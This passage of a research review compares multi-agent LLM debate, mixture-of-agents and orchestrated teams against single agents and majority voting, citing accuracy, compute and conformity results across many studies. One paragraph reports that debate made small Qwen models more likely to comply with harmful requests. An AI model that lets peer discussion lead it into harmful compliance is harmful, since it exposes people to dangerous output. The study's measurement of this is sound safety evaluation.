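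A statistical model that allows for differences between studies gives a similar result. On a task where the baseline scores 50%, its central estimate for the team is about 45%. The 95% range for a new study of the same general kind is 37% to 53%, so a well-run experiment could still find teams a few points ahead. By the audit's calculation, adding two moderately positive studies would be enough for the uncertainty interval of the average difference to include zero.

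### A result in favour of teams

The two category D comparisons come from Wunderlich and colleagues, who looked for the most accurate method at any given budget. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, in 34 settings: a single chain of thought, votes of 5, 10 and 20 samples, twelve sizes of debate, fifteen sizes of mixture-of-agents, and three lengths of self-refinement, in which one agent criticises and rewrites its own answer. Each team was made up of copies of the same model.

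The best results within a budget of about 20 chains of thought were:

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy | Gain over one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | One sample | 64.3% | |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% | 4.4 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% | 5.7 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% | 7.1 |

Debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher, but voting alone achieved 77% of debate's gain and 62% of mixture-of-agents'. Self-refinement scored lower than a single chain of thought despite using more computation, so extra computation does not always help.

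A team is worth using only when the compute budget is fairly large. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets up to three times the computation of one chain of thought, because mixture-of-agents needs more than that. At about five times, mixture-of-agents had most of its eventual gain. They also found that adding agents helped debate more reliably than adding rounds, and that mixture-of-agents worked best with one more proposer than layers. Across all the methods, extra computation helped most on difficult questions. At 15 to 20 times the computation of one chain, average accuracy rose by 9.0 points on questions that the model usually got wrong and by 2.2 points on those it usually got right.

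The mixture's accuracy depended more on the size of the proposers than on the size of the aggregator. With 70B proposers and an 8B aggregator, accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. With 8B proposers and a 70B aggregator, it fell to 52.9%, well below a single chain of thought from the 70B model. Evidently, an aggregator given poor answers does not simply solve the problem itself. The result depends heavily on the quality of the first answers, as it does in a vote.

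The leads over voting are small relative to the uncertainty. Each accuracy has a margin of about ±3 points. All methods answered the same questions, which makes the differences between them more precise than if each had answered different ones. If two methods' right and wrong answers correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. Mixture-of-agents then leads voting by 1.9 standard errors and debate leads it by 0.9, both below the usual threshold of 1.96. A higher correlation would make the mixture-of-agents lead significant.

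Choosing the best of many settings also favours the teams, which were tried in twelve and fifteen settings against three for the vote. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulation of teams that were no better than the baseline, picking the best of 20 designs on 100 questions overstated its advantage by 6.9 points. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would be around 2 points with 1,000 questions. Picking the best of three settings would overstate the vote's accuracy by perhaps half as much, which leaves the teams with an unfair advantage of roughly one point. That could account for most of debate's lead but less than half of mixture-of-agents' lead. Mixture-of-agents also kept improving as it grew and had the best trade-off between cost and accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard too, which would be unlikely if its lead were only luck.

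### Why the two experiments disagree

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar comparison on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 8B. In one multi-agent setup, five agents debated for three rounds. In the other, a mixture-of-agents, five copies of the model answered, five read those answers and one wrote the final reply. As a baseline, the study had the same model answer each question 16 times and plotted the accuracy of votes over 1 to 16 of those answers against the number of tokens used.

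| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Gap to voting at the same cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy pass | 40.8% | 1,172 | |
| Vote of 16 | 58.1% | 13,982 | |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 | −1.5 (−6.5 to +3.5) |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 | −7.2 (−11.8 to −2.8) |

Debate was about as good as voting, though the interval is wide enough that debate could be modestly better or worse by a larger margin. Mixture-of-agents was clearly worse than voting. Both still beat the greedy pass by at least 10 points, so they would have looked successful without the comparison with voting. Part of that lead comes from the 16% of greedy calls in which the program found no readable answer, often because the model had reached its token limit, and counted the question as wrong.

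A vote on the debaters' first answers would have scored about 55.9% and used 78% fewer tokens than the whole debate. The debate scored 15.9 points more than the greedy pass, and a vote would have captured about 15.1 of those points before any agent read another's reply. A placebo debate, in which agents received messages about a different question, scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points less than the real debate, so relevant messages made little difference to this model on these questions.

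Mixture-of-agents led voting by 2.7 points in one experiment and trailed it by 7.2 in the other, a difference of 9.9 points. Both experiments used MMLU-Pro, although with different samples of questions, so the benchmark alone cannot explain the difference.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In the audit, teams of models with up to 14 billion parameters trailed baselines of categories B and C by 9.0 points on average, while teams of larger open-weight models trailed them by 3.2. However, Wunderlich and colleagues also repeated their experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the other experiment. Their best type of mixture scored 51.2%, almost the same as the 50.8% in the other experiment. But none of their 8B settings, including the votes, reached 53%, so the mixture can have trailed voting by at most 1.8 points. Even with the same model and benchmark, the two experiments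 still differ by more than five of the 9.9 points. Taken at face value, these figures mean that model size can explain less than half of the disagreement.

The two 8B experiments differ most in their voting accuracy, which was 58.1% in one and less than 53% in the other. Chance could explain this gap, since an accuracy measured on 250 questions has a margin of about ±6 points. The methods also differed. Wunderlich and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and suspect that compression hurt the 8B model more than the 70B one. For each final answer, they asked the model to choose an option and took the most probable one, while the other experiment used a program to find the answer in the model's text. A vote of 16 can still give the right answer when a few replies are unreadable, but a mixture-of-agents depends on its last reply. About 5% of all calls in the mixture had no readable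 answer. If the final calls failed at that rate, that would explain a good part of the 7.2-point deficit.

The two experiments also measured computation differently. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts input and output tokens equally. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time from the number of calculations and the time spent moving the model's parameters to the processor. Under their assumptions, an output token takes about 12.5 times as long as an input token, because the model can process its input all at once but has to write its output one token at a time. Their measure favours teams, because many of the tokens teams use are input.

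In the PACE experiment, debate moves from 1.5 points behind voting to 0.2 points ahead when only output tokens are counted. This measure ignores the tokens that agents read, so it favors multi-agent systems even more than running time does. Mixture-of-agents still trails voting by 4.8 points. The way compute is measured can therefore change the result when debate and voting are close, but it explains only about a quarter of the disagreement over mixture-of-agents.

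The number of samples in the vote affects the result about as much. In the 8B experiment, debate was 1.4 points ahead of a vote over 8 samples, 1.5 behind a vote over 16, and 2.6 behind a vote over 24, a comparison Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added after the planned analysis. All three intervals include zero, but the trend shows how a small pool can make a team look better. For the 70B model, voting peaked at 10 samples, so a larger pool would probably not have removed the teams' lead.

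Testing both model sizes with the same prompts, questions and way of reading answers would distinguish between these explanations. The test would still cover only models from 2024 without built-in reasoning. Wunderlich and colleagues leave open whether a team of reasoning models would keep any of the lead.

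## Why can exchanging messages help one model and hurt another?

On arithmetic, debate did much better than voting with GPT-3.5 and much worse with Qwen2.5-7B. Debate used more computation than voting in both cases, so computation can't explain why debate helped one model and hurt the other. The difference must come from how agents respond to each other's messages.

### Corrections and reversals

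Suppose that a share p of the agents have the right answer before they exchange messages. Each wrong agent then switches to the right answer with probability a, and each right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. Since a share 1 − p of the agents start out wrong, the round changes accuracy by

(1 − p)a − pb.

Suppose that in one round of messages, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability b. The team's accuracy p stays the same if it starts at a / (a + b), rises if it starts below that threshold, and falls if it starts above. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A team at 60% gains 6 points (0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06), while a team at 90% loses 6 points (0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06). The second team loses accuracy even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to switch as a right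 one, because it has nine right agents for every wrong one. More rounds would bring both teams closer to 75%, with each round leaving 1 − a − b, or 60%, of the remaining distance.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who derives this threshold, assumes that a and b stay constant however many peers are right. But when most agents are right, a wrong agent reads mostly right answers and should be easier to correct. If every agent copied a random peer, a would equal p and b would equal 1 − p, so the change would be (1 − p)p − p(1 − p), which is zero at any accuracy. If every agent in a large team adopted the majority answer, messages would help whenever more than half of the agents were right. Because the threshold depends on a and b staying constant, the formula doesn't prove that debate must hurt accurate models.

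The design of a debate affects both how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it turns right ones wrong. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues compared five debate methods with direct answering. ChatEval and AgentVerse, which give the agents different roles, corrected many wrong answers but also turned many right ones wrong. Exchange-of-Thought and the method of Du and colleagues did less of both.

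Similarly accurate models can react very differently to disagreement. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, Abbasloo (2026) had 21 models answer questions from GSM8K and MMLU, read an objection from a second copy of the same model, and answer again. The second copy had instructions to disagree even with correct answers. All 21 models lost accuracy on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.1% to 93.6%, while GPT-5-chat fell from 96.4% to 56.2%. GPT-5-chat therefore abandoned at least 41% of its correct answers, and o3 at least 3.6%. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary debate, where agents aren't told to object.

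### Agreement without better answers

Choi and colleagues argue that debate by itself does not make agents more accurate on average. In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its count. After each round, the agent increases each answer's count by the number of agents that gave that answer.

Suppose five agents each start with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. Each is right with probability 60%, so on average three of the five answers are right. When an agent adds these answers to its counts, the expected share of the right answer is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 60%. A particular debate may push the agents towards the truth or away from it, but their average chance of being right over many debates stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.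 The result holds for an agent as long as the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is.

Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when the individual agents stay as accurate as before. With five independent agents, each right 60% of the time, the vote is right 68.3% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

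The main weakness of this argument is that the agents in the theoretical model count answers without weighing the reasons for them. A sound proof has no more influence than a bad one, so the conclusion is largely built into the assumptions. Choi and colleagues support the model with measurements showing that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. But a martingale does not fully explain their worst case. Qwen2.5-7B got 81.4% on arithmetic in a single run, so complete agreement should have lowered the vote's accuracy only to about 81%. It fell to 76% after two revisions and 67% after three, so the individual answers probably got worse too.

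Choi and colleagues also tried to preserve correct answers during debate. In one variant, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. In another, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After two revisions, both variants raised Qwen's average over seven benchmarks from 73.3% to 76.3%. This recovered most of the accuracy lost in debate, but a vote on the first answers still scored slightly higher, at 76.9%.

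A third variant used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer once it was correct, and reached 82.9% after five revisions. This is a high estimate of what better persuasion could achieve, because an agent that keeps guessing on a multiple-choice question and stops only at the right answer will do well without any persuasion.

### Measuring conformity

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured how often agents changed their answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Each team consisted of ten copies of one model, which worked for three rounds and then voted. In the debates, each agent read shortened solutions from the other nine. In one control, agents revised their answers without reading anyone else's, and in another, they read solutions to unrelated problems. The two benchmarks were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with large and unusual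 ones, and a set of difficult MMLU subjects.

The threshold column applies the formula a / (a + b) to their measurements. All figures are percentages:

| Model and benchmark | Wrong agents corrected (a) | Right agents misled (b) | Threshold | Debate | Unrelated messages | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.8 | 6.9 | 73 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.7 | 70.0 | 13 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
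| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 8.0 | 10.9 | 42 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 18.9 | 12.9 | 59 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 17.7 | 14.8 | 54 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 15.8 | 21.4 | 42 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate never beat self-correction, although it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Ministral's threshold was 13% on one benchmark and 54% on the other, so a threshold measured on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the threshold on another.

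The unrelated messages help separate the harm caused by extra text from the harm caused by the content of the messages. On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 27.6 points lower in debate than with self-correction, and 17.0 points of that loss appeared even when the messages were unrelated to the question. The extra text therefore seems to be the main cause of Ministral's loss. Qwen did not show this problem on GSM-Hard. It scored higher with unrelated messages than with relevant ones, which suggests that the content of its peers' answers lowered its accuracy.

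On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the most popular answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. This conformity isn't necessarily a fault, because the popular answer is often correct. Limiting the number of peers each agent read did little to reduce it. On GSM-Hard, agents that read two peers adopted the popular answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for those that read nine. These results cover only small models, and all the tests except Qwen's on GSM-Hard used just 100 questions.

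### What a message leaves out

Messages can also do harm by omission. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, makes this argument with information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's final agent has to rely on. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the team writes M using only C, M adds nothing about Y for a reader who already has C, so I(Y; M | C) = 0. There are two ways to add up the information in C and M together:

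I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), which is the data-processing inequality. An agent with access to C could write the team's messages itself and answer from them as the team does, so the lowest achievable error rate with C is no higher than with M.

This argument applies to readers that make the best possible use of what they read, and language models are far from that. The gem question contains everything needed to find the answer, 595, but a model can still get it wrong. A chain of thought is also derived entirely from the question, so by the same argument it adds no information. Yet it greatly improved the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K, because written steps make the information easier to use. Messages between agents could help in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi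 acknowledges this limit in a related proof, which shows that messages add no information if all agents start with the same evidence, but does not show that voting beats debate for the same number of tokens.

Messages can add information when agents start with different evidence and pass it on. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B all received the same clues favouring a wrong answer, and each also privately received two of the six clues favouring the right one. A single agent with all the clues scored 92.5%. The five agents scored 18.2% after debating, below the 25% expected from guessing, and all five reported all their private clues on only 6% of questions.

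Tran and Kiela tested their argument on FRAMES and on MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. There were five team designs:

- In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
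- In the parallel-subtask design, workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- In the parallel-role design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- In debate, two agents answer and criticise each other.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The averages over the four models and two benchmarks, in per cent, were:

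| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

At 100 tokens, four of the five team designs beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because the limit left almost no room for useful reasoning. The Gemini models also did not follow token limits exactly, and a team's several calls produced more visible reasoning than one call. From 500 tokens on, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over the best team fell from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. Systems did not have to use their whole allowance, and the single agent used much less of it than the teams did.

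Unlike the average across models, the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 3 to 5 points higher on MuSiQue with debate than as a single agent at every token limit from 500 up. Telling the single agent to look for ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering cut debate's average lead from 3.8 points to 1.6, so some of debate's advantage came from making the model think longer.

On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 124 questions only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but it also led the team away from the question. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent solved, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

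Tran and Kiela also damaged the text that Qwen3-30B had to read. When they masked 30% of the words or replaced them with random ones, the single agent did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team did better. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences and had a small lead when they deleted 70% of the words. Since both systems read the same damaged text, the data-processing inequality still implies that an ideal single agent would do at least as well as the team. The team's wins must come from handling the text better, which the inequality doesn't cover.

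### When a shorter context helps

A single agent's context fills up with old searches, failed attempts and other material that it no longer needs. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, weigh the benefit of removing this clutter against the information that messages lose. They point out that a team with unlimited messages could pass on its whole context and reproduce any single agent's answer. Once the work is divided in the same way, any difference must come from shortening the messages. They express the benefit of condensing a context C into a message M as

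H(C | M) − βΔ.

Here H(C | M) is the amount of information that the message leaves out, Δ is how much of that information the next agent needed, and β is how much that loss matters. Yu and colleagues assume that β is larger for stronger models, which can find what they need in a cluttered context. In an invented example, a message leaves out 100 units of information, 20 of which the next agent needed. For a weak model with β = 2, the benefit is 100 − 2 × 20 = 60. For a strong model with β = 8, it is 100 − 8 × 20 = −60, so the same message would hurt performance.

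They tested this on five agentic benchmarks. Their baseline was a single agent that worked through the same subtasks as the team but could read the full history. The team's gains, in points, were:

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | The object's location | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (web research) | Very little, as the searches are independent | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
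| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | Mostly local details | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Product details and browsing history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Details from the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact records and earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The strongest model's results fit the theory well. The model gained a little where a short message was enough and lost 23.3 points where the agents had to keep a whole itinerary consistent. The theory is less convincing as a predictor of new results, because Yu and colleagues did not measure β, and they judged from each task's structure how much the messages needed to contain.

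They also removed useful details from the messages, which should hurt stronger models more. This happened on ALFWorld, where accuracy fell by 5.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B and by 1.5 for each of the other two models. On WebShop, however, GPT-4o-mini lost 7.8 points and Qwen3.5-27B lost only 1.0.

The baseline makes the teams' gains on ALFWorld look larger, because dividing the task into subtasks made a single agent worse there. Compared with an ordinary single agent, the team scored 17.9 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B and 4.5 points higher with GPT-4o-mini, but 0.8 points lower with Qwen3.5-27B. Short messages helped Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model, recover most, but not all, of what it had lost when the task was divided.

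### Mixing different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may confirm an error instead of correcting it. Models with different training should share fewer errors, but adding a weaker model lowers the average quality of the answers. If one model is right on 80% of two-option questions and two others are right on 60%, a majority vote of the three would do worse than the best model alone, getting only 74.4% right even if their errors are independent.

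Zhang and colleagues tested mixed teams by choosing at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent wrote something. These are the average accuracies over nine benchmarks:

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed | Mixed minus better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% | +2.3 |
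| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixed teams improved on the average of the two single-model teams by 2.7% to 8.2%. Compared with the better of those teams, mixing added at most 2.4 points. It helped mainly on questions that only one of the two models could solve in its own debate, as one would expect if diversity helps. However, GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks with a single chain of thought, higher than any of the mixed teams. The prompts for Du and colleagues' debate included no request for step-by-step reasoning, and adding one improved both the single-model and the mixed debates. A mixed team with better prompts might therefore outperform the single chain of thought.

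Making agents' errors less similar doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the agents' right and wrong answers fell by 0.175, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. In Abbasloo's experiment, GPT-5 scored 5.4 to 14 points higher on GSM8K when the objection came from a different model instead of a copy of itself. Even so, its scores of 87.4% to 96.0% were below the 96.8% it had scored before reading any objection.

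Messages can also reduce a mixed team's diversity. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave optimisation problems to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a program scored each solution from 0 to 1. Every team of copies of one model scored zero on at least one problem, but the mixed team never did. Once agents read one another's full solutions, their new solutions became more alike within one round. Compared with working independently, debate raised the average score of same-model teams by 0.012 and lowered that of mixed teams by 0.078. Mixture-of-agents, whose proposers work independently, slightly raised the scores of both.

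Part of this contrast arises because a mixed team working independently is a harder baseline to improve on. In a separate test on three problems, the benefit of using different models also depended heavily on one problem, on which GPT-4o gave the same good answer every time. Using different models added 0.188 to the score across all three problems, but only 0.014 without that one. None of the multi-agent methods beat the best single-agent baseline on average.

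Ann and colleagues got opposite results from mixed debate on two problems with strict rules. In a knapsack problem, a solution is invalid if the chosen items weigh too much, and a critic can fix it by removing an item. Mixed teams found a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two out of ten for same-model teams. The other problem banned solutions containing three evenly spaced numbers, which are hard to spot among the many combinations. Mixed teams failed in all ten runs, while same-model teams succeeded in six. The mixed teams used the same three models on both problems. In the threshold formula, criticism that agents can easily check probably raises a, while criticism they can't check may mostly raise b.

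## Do multi-agent gains shrink as models improve?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tested whether the gains of early multi-agent frameworks persist on a newer model. They compared published results for three frameworks using older OpenAI models with results using Gemini 2.0 Flash. MetaGPT imitates a software company, in which managers, an architect, an engineer and a tester pass their work down a chain. Self-Collaboration divides programming between an analyst, a coder and a tester. The third is the debate framework of Du and colleagues. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python programming problems.

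| Framework and test | Older models: one agent | Older models: team | Errors removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash: one agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash: team | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.7% | 63% | 90.2% | 93.2% | 31% |
| Self-Collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% | 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% | 80.8% | 6% |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77.0% | 85.0% | 35% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 13% |

The gains fell from 20.7, 16.0 and 8.0 points to 3.0, 1.2 and 0.8. (Gao and colleagues report the older gains on HumanEval and GSM8K as 10.7 and 9 points, but those figures don't match the accuracies they report.) The gains shrank partly because a model that already scores 90% can't gain 20 points, but the multi-agent systems also removed a smaller share of the errors.

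The comparison changes more than the model, though. Gao and colleagues could not reproduce Self-Collaboration's original results, so they rewrote its prompts and dropped the tester. In the HumanEval row, the Gemini scores match those they report elsewhere for Self-Collaboration, so the row seems to compare two different frameworks. When they did run MetaGPT on HumanEval, with GPT-4o, it scored 79.3% and the single agent scored 92.7%.

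Their own runs of debate are a better test, because the framework stays the same while the model changes. For each model, they count the questions that the single agent alone, the team alone, both, or neither answered correctly. The AIME test uses 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The counts give the following single-agent scores and gains from debate.

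| Model | GSM8K | Gain | MATH-500 | Gain | AIME | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0% | +0.4 | 36.8% | +5.4 | 0.0% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.6% | 0.0 | | | 1.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4% | +0.2 | | | 6.7% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | −0.4 | 76.8% | +1.8 | 13.3% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93.2% | −0.4 | | | 16.7% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% | +0.8 | 91.6% | +2.6 | 25.0% | +13.3 |
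| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | | | 88.3% | +3.3 |

On GSM8K, debate's gain was already close to zero with GPT-3.5. Du and colleagues found an 8-point gain on 100 questions with an earlier version of GPT-3.5, but a test of a later version on 500 questions found a gain of only 0.4 points. The drop from 8.0 to 0.8 points should therefore not be attributed to a better model.

On AIME, the gain from debate grew and then shrank as models improved. Debate solved eight problems that Gemini 2.0 Flash alone had missed and lost none that it had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone missed only seven problems, and debate solved two of them. Debate therefore added fewer points with Gemini 2.5 Pro but removed a larger share of the errors, 29% compared with 18%, although a share based on seven problems is very uncertain. The share of errors removed also rose on MATH-500, from 9% with GPT-3.5 to 31% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

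These gains required many more tokens than a single agent uses. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate on AIME used 220 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens. On GSM8K, the multi-agent system used 13 times as many output tokens and gained less than one point. Because the baseline is a single call, these results can't show whether voting would have achieved the same gain on AIME.

Gao and colleagues explain the small gains by looking at the hardest step in a task. An agent that can do that step usually doesn't need a team, and a team of copies usually can't do a step that one agent can't. In about 80% of cases, the team and the single agent both succeeded or both failed. Gao and colleagues also cut the analyst's plan short to test how much of it a coder needs. About a quarter of the plan gave most of the benefit, and the stronger Gemini models did well with no plan.

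The team also lost some correct answers because of its messages. One AIME problem describes a set A of positive whole numbers and a list of all the finite sets whose largest member is in A. There are 2^(a−1) such sets for each a in A, and the list has 2,024 entries. Since 2,024 = 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, A contains 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, which add up to the correct answer, 55. One solver reached this answer, but the summary sent to the next round contained only a note that the solvers disagreed. The same solver then changed its answer to 28 on the grounds that it had misread the problem.

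Even a team with no average gain can solve some tasks that the single agent misses. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, a single Gemini 2.0 Flash agent solved 89 problems that the team missed, while the team solved 83 that the single agent missed. Gao and colleagues tried the single agent first and ran the team only when its answer failed, which raised accuracy from 62.9% to 71.2%. But they used the benchmark's tests to decide which answers had failed, and a second attempt by the single agent would have solved some of those problems too.

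### Debate against voting at different model sizes

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, compared debate with voting instead of a single call. Each method could use up to 16 replies per problem. This table compares a vote of 16 with eight agents debating for two rounds:

| Model | MATH-500, vote | MATH-500, debate | AIME, vote | AIME, debate | Debate's lead on AIME |
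|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 10.0% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 20.0% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 78.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% | −3.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more from debate on very hard problems. The order of the AIME results fits this, but each of the 60 problems counts for 1.7 points, so every difference in the last column is two problems or fewer. The GPT models were also run only once each. On MATH-500, debate was within 1.5 points of voting at every model size, with no trend. Debate's 13-point gain with Gemini 2.0 Flash might therefore have been much smaller if it had been compared with voting.

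Debate could plausibly help on very hard problems by recovering correct answers that a vote would miss. When a model's answers are scattered, a correct answer may appear only once and lose the vote. In debates among four copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the group reached the right answer 64% of the time when only one agent had it at the start. A stronger model produces the right answer more often, so the vote is less likely to need correcting.

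The relationship with size was the opposite for harmful requests. Compared with a single direct answer, debate made the Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters more likely to comply, and the 14-billion-parameter model less likely. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first round, in which most copies of the larger model already refused. Weak models can spread bad answers through a group as well as good ones, so they do not always gain more from discussion than stronger models do.

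### Where the 45% threshold comes from

School mathematics and short programs leave a team little work to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested longer, agentic tasks in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the Nature Machine Intelligence version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The article covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, system design and benchmark. The nine models come from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families.

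Besides the single agent, there were four team designs. The independent design has three agents that don't communicate. The centralised design has an orchestrator with three workers, the decentralised design has three agents that debate, and the hybrid design adds messages between workers to the orchestrator. Kim and colleagues report these average success rates:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with workers | Best team design | Best team's gain in points |
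|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) | +0.6 |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −22.2 |
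| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +3.5 |

The paper's headline range, from +80.8% to −70.0%, refers to relative changes. The +80.8% is the orchestrator's 28.2-point gain on finance, and the −70.0% is the independent design's 39.8-point drop on PlanCraft, from 56.8% to 17.0%.

The finance questions divide well among agents. One can read the news, another can read the company's regulatory filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. Crafting a diorite wall in Minecraft does not divide well. A single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite and crafts the wall. The team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary.

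Kim and colleagues matched only reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt. The orchestrated teams had almost the same average success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens could explain some of the teams' gains, and they make the teams' losses more convincing.

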